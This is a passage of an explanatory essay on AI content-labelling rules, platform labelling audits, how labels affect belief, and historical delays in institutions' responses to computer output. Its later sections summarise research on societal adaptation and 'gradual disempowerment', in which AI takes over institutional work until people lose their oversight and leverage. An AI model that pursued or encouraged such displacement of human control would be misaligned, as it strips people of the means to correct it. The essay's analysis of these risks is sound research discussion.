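China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They consist of measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, along with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. AI services must put a visible label on content that could confuse the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Under the standard, the lettering on a picture must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shorter side.

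People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden label. If a platform finds the label, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user has declared AI use, it says the content may be AI-generated. If it detects only other traces of AI, it says it suspects the content is AI-generated. These three levels are sensible because they let a platform warn viewers without claiming to know more than it does. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

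Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the EU's labelling duties. The EU postponed one of them by four months, and only for existing systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026 |
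| Put machine-readable marks on the output of new systems | Companies that supply the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Put the same marks on the output of systems already on the market before that date | Companies that supply the system | 2 December 2026 |
| Visibly label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed | People and organisations using AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |

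All of these duties are now in force. The law firm Cobalt explains that a longer postponement, to December 2027 for some systems, applies to separate rules for high-risk AI. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to mark their output, according to another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply with the Act. It asks AI companies to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and to give the public a free way to check for their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must also provide a common way to find the right detector, so that people don't have to try each company's in turn. IPTC (2026) notes that no current technique meets the Act's requirement to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

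By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code. The list from the European Commission (2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show that their own methods are adequate.

The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) argued that a draft of the code needed stronger privacy provisions, since signed metadata might contain personal information. It also wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Any marking rule is difficult to apply to these models because the developer no longer controls what users do with them.

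The Act has a larger gap on online platforms, where most people see AI images. It exempts individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a fake picture of a flood as a prank may have no duty to label it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and suggests prominent labels for deepfakes as one way to do so, but does not require them. China gives platforms a direct duty to label, which is the better design because platforms have the last chance to add a label before the public sees a picture. California also addressed this gap with a 2025 law. In January 2027, large platforms there are due to start showing users the origin information in files, and they may not knowingly remove it.

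### How many posts the platforms labelled

One way auditors have measured labelling is to upload material they know to be AI-generated. In October 2025 Indicator reported that it had published 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

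In the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Instagram's apparent improvement since March may partly reflect a different mix of AI tools and a much smaller sample, but the platforms seem to be getting better at labelling. Free tools could detect marks in 15 of the 17 files, so the platforms still had little excuse for the uploads they missed.

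The other method is to look at what ordinary users post, which is harder because auditors must first decide which posts are AI-generated. In June 2025 AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, found labels on about half of the AI images in TikTok search results. On Instagram it found labels on 23 per cent, but that was only three of 13 posts.

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Most came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They found 43 deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14, or 33 per cent. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. They counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. In fact, five posts they had judged genuine or uncertain carried a platform's AI label.

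The lower rate for real posts than for test uploads is unsurprising, because the test files came straight from the AI tools with their marks intact, while people often edit, save and repost pictures before most viewers see them. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

Advertisers are easier to hold responsible than anonymous users, but they seem to disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The count relies on the company's own detector, and the law doesn't require a label on every ad that uses AI. But even if half of the detector's flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be close to zero.

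### How labels change what people believe

A label can have little effect even when readers see it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw the message labeled as written by an expert AI model, some saw it labeled as written by a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it means that a label offers little protection against a propagandist who uses AI to write persuasive messages in bulk.

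Labels have more effect on whether people think something is accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative sample of British adults, those who saw an AI label on an article rated it as less accurate. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi had found a similar effect with news headlines, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed AI had written the entire article.

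The most worrying result comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. They judged true and false claims shown with either human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, as intended. But it also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They apparently took the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

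That is a serious problem when platforms miss so many deepfakes. If two-thirds of deepfakes carry no label, labelling the other third could make the unlabelled ones more convincing. The study tested unlabelled human-made images, not missed deepfakes, but viewers would have no way to tell the two apart.

Labels might work better if they warned people that a post may mislead them, instead of saying how it was made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which such warnings discouraged people from sharing misleading posts more than AI labels did. However, a platform must judge whether a post is misleading before adding a warning, which is slower and more controversial than reading a file's metadata to apply an AI label.

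### Why email was easier

The case for AI labels is that they cost very little and help honest people. An illustrator can avoid misunderstandings by declaring AI use, and a platform can use the labels to let people filter out AI content. The main objection is that people who want to deceive will avoid the label, just as some authors hide AI use from journals and some applicants hide it from the Copyright Office. This is true of determined deceivers, but much misleading content comes from people who are careless or who repost something they believe, and automatic labels can catch some of it.

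The email label avoided most of these difficulties because it helped whoever applied it. An AI label can reduce a post's audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with labeled posts, so creators who earn money from views have a reason to leave the label off, and will use it honestly only out of conscience or because of enforcement.

The email label also had a single, clear use. A program that finds "auto-replied" doesn't reply, and it doesn't use the label to judge whether the message is true. People have to interpret an AI label, and they often get it wrong. Forgetting the email label at worst caused the kind of loop that had occurred before the label existed, but a missing AI label can leave viewers worse off than if there were no labels at all.

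Labels for authentic pictures would have incentives closer to those of email. Some cameras and phones can already attach a C2PA record when they take a photograph, and news photographers have a reason to use it because they want people to believe their pictures. The California law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer something similar from 2028. But viewers could make the same mistake in reverse and dismiss a real picture that has no label because the photographer had an old phone.

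## How fast did institutions respond, and what does that imply for advanced AI?

A Nebraska court ruled on computer printouts in the same case that raised the question, while translators waited about half a century for an international standard on correcting machine translations. The table compares these delays, with the time since the first known encounter in brackets. In the rows for standards, "binding rule" means the first published standard, which is voluntary and binds only those who claim to follow it.

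| Institution and output | First known encounter | First written position | First binding rule | Last major revision | What prompted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office, computer-made works | 1956, if the "Push Button Bertha" story is right | 1965 (9 years) | 1973, examiners' manual (17 years) | 2023, duty to disclose AI material | Applications |
| US Copyright Office, AI-generated pictures | November 2018 | August 2019 (9 months) | March 2023 (over 4 years) | January 2025, report on AI | Thaler's application, then Midjourney images |
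| UK Parliament, computer-generated works | By 1977 | 1977 | 1988 (11 years) | None; government proposed repeal in 2026 | Lobbying |
| US state courts, printouts | 1965 | 1965 (same case) | 1965, in Nebraska (same case) | 2017, written certificates in federal courts | A lawsuit |
| English criminal courts, computer documents | By 1968 | 1968, for civil courts only | 1984, section 69 (16 years) | 1999, repeal | Law Commission advice, for the repeal |
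| UK government, presumption of reliability after Horizon | December 2019 | January 2025, call for evidence (5 years) | None yet (almost 7 years) | None | Wrongful convictions |
| US federal rules committee, AI evidence | 2023 | 2025, draft Rule 707 (2 years) | None yet (3 years) | May 2026, new draft | Concern about future cases |
| US trial judges, invented citations | March 2023 | May 2023 (11 weeks) | May 2023 (11 weeks) | Varies by court | Press coverage of *Mata* |
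| Publishers, SCIgen papers | 2005 | 2014 (9 years) | None known | None known | An outside researcher |
| *Nature* and *Science*, chatbot text | November 2022 | January 2023 (8 weeks) | January 2023 (8 weeks) | November 2023, *Science* drops its ban | Papers naming ChatGPT as an author |
| *Annals of Mathematics*, computer-assisted proofs | 1998 | About 2005 (7 years) | About 2005 (7 years) | None known | Hales's proof |
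| ISO, post-editing of translations | By 1966 | 2015, excluded from ISO 17100 (49 years) | 2017, ISO 18587 (51 years) | Under way in 2026 | Wide commercial use |
| Standards and medical bodies, heart traces | Early 1960s | 2003 (about 40 years) | 2003 (about 40 years) | 2007, advice that a physician review every reading | Programs that disagreed |

Several of these lags, including the Copyright Office's nine years, depend heavily on the starting date. ISO published its post-editing standard 51 years after the ALPAC report, which described post-editing long before there was much of an industry to regulate, but only two years after deciding to leave post-editing out of another standard.

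Journals responded very quickly if the count starts with ChatGPT's release, since *Nature* announced its rule eight weeks later. If ChatGPT's text was a better version of an old kind of output rather than a new kind, the lag is almost eighteen years, because a conference had accepted a SCIgen paper in 2005.

### Why some institutions moved faster

An institution that can change its own policy can respond faster than one that needs a statute. *Nature*'s editors acted without legislation, as did Judge Starr when he ordered lawyers to certify their filings. Britain, by contrast, took eleven years to get from the Whitford report to an Act. The federal rules committee can write its own drafts but needs approval from the bodies above it.

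But many institutions that were free to act quickly did not. ISO's members could have agreed on a post-editing standard decades earlier. After Kaminstein raised the question, the Copyright Office took eight years to put the human authorship requirement in its manual. Having to pass legislation seems to set a minimum delay, but it cannot explain the longest lags in the table.

The amount of output explains some of the delay. The Copyright Office had little reason to hurry in 1965, when it knew of few computer-made works. ISO acted once many translation companies were selling post-edited work. But *Nature* made its rule when it knew of only four articles crediting ChatGPT, while publishers left most of the 243 known SCIgen papers online. Editors in 2023 were probably reacting to the number of papers they expected, since ChatGPT was already famous.

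Scandals have only sometimes led to new rules. Judge Starr issued his order within days of newspapers reporting the invented cases in *Mata*. Horizon was a far worse scandal, and it led to compensation, an Act quashing convictions and a call for evidence, but no new rule on computer evidence. A scandal seems to change a rule quickly when the person or body that can change it can also be blamed. After Horizon, the ministers who could have changed the rule could blame the Post Office instead.

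The explanation that institutions respond faster when errors harm them fits more of the cases in the table. Judges lose hours looking for cases that don't exist, and editors have to retract papers with invented results. Both groups had written rules within three months. Horizon's errors harmed sub-postmasters, and when a computer misread a heart trace, patients took drugs they didn't need. The institutions responsible for the rules in those two cases lost much less and moved much more slowly. SCIgen doesn't fit the explanation as well, because it embarrassed publishers and they still did little about it.

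All these explanations are harder to test because ChatGPT prompted both of the quickest rules of 2023. Their speed may reflect ChatGPT's unusual publicity more than anything about journals or courts. Both rules also extended existing duties, since *Nature* already expected authors to take responsibility for their papers and lawyers already had to check their filings. Applying an existing duty to a new tool is much quicker than agreeing on a new duty. Speed also did not make the rules effective. *Science* dropped its ban within ten months, and very few authors obeyed the disclosure rules.

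### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

The idea that institutions lag behind technology is at least a century old. The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that inventions change how people live and work, while laws and customs adjust only later and fit badly in the meantime. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery injured many workers, but American law kept requiring them to prove that their employer was at fault until states adopted compensation schemes.

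Gary Marchant, an American law professor, wrote about a modern version, the "pacing problem", in 2011. He argued that the gap between technology and law was growing because lawmakers tend to write rules for the technology of the time, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to change those rules. ISO 18587 is an example of the first problem, because it declared that no program could equal a human translator. Rule 707's timetable of at least six years supports his point about slowness.

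Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, had already questioned the picture of law racing to keep up in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). She distinguished four problems that a new technology can cause:

- People may start doing something that needs a rule of its own, as when email programs began answering each other.
- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. British law gives an AI-generated picture an author but leaves open which of several parties that is.
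- An existing rule may cover too much or too little. If Parliament restored section 69, it would now apply to text messages.
- The reason for a rule may disappear. Section 9(3) was meant to reward investment in computer-generated works, which an AI service can now make for very little.

Her account is more useful for judging the table, because a quick response does not help equally with all four. Parliament legislated on computer-generated works decades before image generators arrived, yet its rule remains unclear. Waiting would have let courts work on real disputes. But waiting would have worked poorly for email loops, since each day without a fix allowed more of them.

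### A small sample chosen with hindsight

The table's thirteen rows are not independent. The Copyright Office appears twice, two of the shortest lags involve ChatGPT, and both rows on English evidence concern the same body of law. A different choice of cases could easily change the pattern.

Successful responses are also harder to find than failures. If a weather service or a bank adopted a sensible rule about computer output in 1970, it probably left no lawsuit or public inquiry for historians to study. The label that stops email programs from answering each other is a rare example of such a rule that is well documented. Institutions that never noticed a problem are missing as well, because they made no response that could be dated.

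Two of the lags are still growing, because the British government has not replaced the presumption of reliability and Rule 707 has not taken effect. Leaving out these unfinished cases would make institutions look faster than they are. Averaging the finished cases would be of little use, since they include responses as different as a judge's order and an international standard.

The sample is also mostly American and British. Courts in China and the Registrar in India reached different answers on AI-generated pictures, so other countries' lags may differ too. An article in Lawfare argues that governments may build very different institutions depending on how they see AI. Its examples include the United Arab Emirates, which appointed the world's first AI minister, and Britain, which set up an institute to test AI systems out of concern about harm.

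The table shows that institutions are not always slow, and that a well-known problem with many victims does not guarantee a quick rule. It does not give the probability that a particular institution will respond to advanced AI in time.

### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

Seven years is a short time to write a rule if the technology takes thirty years to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and to take decades to transform the economy and society. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's decisions to adopt them, and they think each stage has its own speed limits.

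They have since qualified the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that it is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms", and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They reject the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will overcome these limits. Some of those executives predict a century's worth of progress in a few years.

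Measurements of AI progress give each side some support. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continued, the best score would rise another 42 points during a three-year rule-making. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored about 10 points more than o1-mini, released seven months earlier. But a high score does not show that a model can do an employee's job well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the group tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Kapoor and colleagues likewise report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by leading AI agents.

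The evidence on adoption is also mixed. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", but Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

Particular institutions can change quickly even if the whole economy changes slowly. A factory may have to replace machinery before it can use a new technology, but a scientist only has to open a web page. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release, most biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance. Courts, journals and copyright offices deal largely in text and images, so they are among the easiest places to use AI. Narayanan acknowledges that AI researchers and software engineers have had to adapt early. Editors and judges have too, so they may not have much time to adjust, even if other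 institutions have decades.

### What happens to a price during a three-year rule-making

Suppose that an agency takes three years to make a rule, about the time between image generators reaching the public and China's current labelling rules taking effect. Meanwhile, AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. They covered mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, so over three years it would fall by a factor of

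13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197

An AI task that cost $1,000 when the agency started would cost about 46 cents when the rule applied.

That figure is an average, and the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that the price fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. In their example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

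The age of the capability therefore matters. If the agency starts as soon as the capability appears, and the yearly rate slides smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the cost falls about 1,700-fold in three years. If the agency starts two years later, most of the total fall has already happened, but the cost still falls about 100-fold over the next three years, which takes the $1,000 task to around $10.

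Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, or 125- to 1,000-fold over three years. Even a 125-fold decline would undermine a rule that relied on AI being expensive. For example, an agency might require a licence only from companies that spend more than a certain amount on a system, because few others could build one. A few years later, many small companies might be able to build an equivalent system for less than that.

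The same problem affects rules that rely on effort. Peer review, for example, relied on the time it took to write a paper to limit submissions. Editors never made that limit a written rule, so it disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it.

The calculation does not mean that harm grows 2,200-fold, because cost may not have been what held people back. A lower price would not have made the invented cases that Steven Schwartz got from ChatGPT in 2023 any more dangerous to his client. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A company using AI must pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs may fall much more slowly. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, asked how much of the decline reflects investors covering AI companies' losses.

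A rule about conduct can also still work after a large fall in price. A lawyer must check that a cited case exists whether the research cost $1,000 or nothing. ISO's requirement for a qualified post-editor likewise applies to any system, although companies may become less willing to pay for one as the machine's share of the bill approaches zero.

Changes in quality can matter as much as changes in price. In Epoch AI research published in December 2026, American adults correctly identified pictures from early versions of Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54 per cent, close to chance. A rule that relied on users or officials to recognise AI pictures by eye might have seemed reasonable when proposed and been useless by the time it took effect.

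### Preparing before the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that falling costs make it impractical to rely only on controlling who builds and uses AI. It cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper therefore calls for more effort on adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm from AI capabilities that have already spread.

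"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, as fines for invented citations are supposed to do. Defence stops harmful use from succeeding. For example, a court could check citations automatically, so that a fake case might never reach the judge. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as compensation and quashed convictions did for the sub-postmasters.

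Bernardi and colleagues accept that some adaptation happens by default, but they expect that adapting enough will take planning and money. They propose a continuing cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Institutions in the table often skipped the last step. The British government left the presumption of reliability unexamined for about 25 years, and journals adopted disclosure rules without a reliable way to check whether authors obeyed them.

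Other writers have tried to make the idea more practical. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with AI-related shocks, starting with the capacities that would help it cope. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* calls for large, coordinated investments in institutions, arguing that many were struggling before AI arrived.

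These proposals are closer to Kapoor and colleagues' latest position than the usual contrast suggests. Both groups want stronger institutions and think controlling AI models is not enough. They differ more on urgency. Bernardi and colleagues worry that challenges could arrive faster than society can respond, and that some damage could become permanent if nobody intervenes early.

This history may be a poor guide to advanced AI, because most of the institutions learned from mistakes they could at least partly repair. Journals can retract papers, and the Court of Appeal can quash a conviction, although it can't give back the years someone lost. If a failure of advanced AI were severe and irreversible, institutions that waited for a scandal would act too late to undo the harm.

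Preparing early is difficult because it is hard to know what to prepare for. The British rule of 1988 showed foresight, but it addressed weather maps and expert systems. It might be better to prepare measures that are useful whichever risk arrives, such as access to records. After Horizon, experts proposed a right to see a system's list of known faults. That right could also help against an AI system that nobody has built yet, though it would work less well if the system's developers could not identify its faults themselves.

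### What if institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to extrapolating from the past. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to operate. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, so it has reasons besides elections to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many governments could end up in a similar position.

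On this account, competition would encourage the change. A government that kept people in charge of defence or administration might fall behind one that relied on AI, and a company that insisted on human approval might lose to one that did not. In law, AI systems could draft and interpret rules so complicated that people would need AI to understand them. Voting and courts might survive but have much less influence. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power.

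The history in the table cannot test this argument, because people ran every institution in it. Judges, examiners and editors could be slow or careless, but they could also change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues write of institutions' reliance on people throughout history that "we have never seen its absence". Anyone who predicts that courts will eventually correct their errors, as they did after Horizon, is assuming that courts will still need to respond to people like the sub-postmasters.

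*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way the dependence might weaken. Once AI makes decisions quickly, human deliberation looks too slow, so an institution hands more of it to AI. Its staff then lose the skills they would need to challenge the system. The repeal of section 69, which removed an inconvenient human check, is only a limited parallel, because no machine made that decision and people later exposed Horizon's faults.

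People can rely on a machine without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, says that whether deference is harmful depends on its effects, such as whether it distorts what people believe or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. A doctor loses nothing by accepting a correct computer reading. The danger is clearer in the case of the doctors who repeated the computer's mistakes when they would otherwise have read the trace correctly.

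Critics say that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that their scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People organise, form political movements and sometimes react to what they expect AI to do before it does it. The historical record supports Jedlička's point that people resist. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and thousands of people answered Britain's consultation on AI and copyright.

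But the sub-postmasters needed a court that would hear them, and the consultation respondents needed a government that cared about their votes or their industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to weaken. They answer the objection that politics could protect people from economic change by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. Any optimistic forecast does assume that people will keep this leverage, but their argument doesn't establish how soon people might lose it or how strongly they would resist. By October 2026 the subject had reached a wider audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now.

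### Could AI speed up the institutions?

AI can already do some of the checking that used to delay institutions, such as finding invented cases in legal briefs. Mathematicians used ordinary proof-checking programs to certify the Riemann proof within a day. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using the best AI systems defensively, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker systems can exploit them.

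AI would save less time on making rules, because writing the text is often a small part of the work. The federal rules committee had a new draft of Rule 707 about three months after public comments closed, but the earliest the rule could take effect was still more than two years away. A program that drafted it instantly would have saved only those three months. Most of the remaining time goes to consultation, votes and waiting periods.

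AI could shorten some of those stages too. A language model could quickly group the template letters that officials received in Britain's consultation on copyright and AI. But campaigners could use the same model to write thousands of letters that did not look like templates. Officials might then need AI just to keep up, and journals may need it to keep up with the extra papers that AI helps people write.

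Some delay also improves the result. The federal rules committee wrote a stricter draft of Rule 707 after hearing from critics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait leaves time for disputes over credit. Cutting such periods would speed up responses, but institutions would miss some of the objections that help them avoid mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI partly because it could "deploy new regulations almost instantly". That would solve the pacing problem in a narrow sense but worsen the problem they describe, since people would have no time to contest a rule before it applied to them. Institutions can reduce this danger by using AI first for work that a person can easily check. If a program flags a case as nonexistent, a clerk can look it up. It is much harder to confirm that a new rule of evidence is fair to defendants. England took about twenty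 years to discover how badly its presumption about computers could fail defendants, and using a program to draft the rule in seconds would not have revealed this any sooner.
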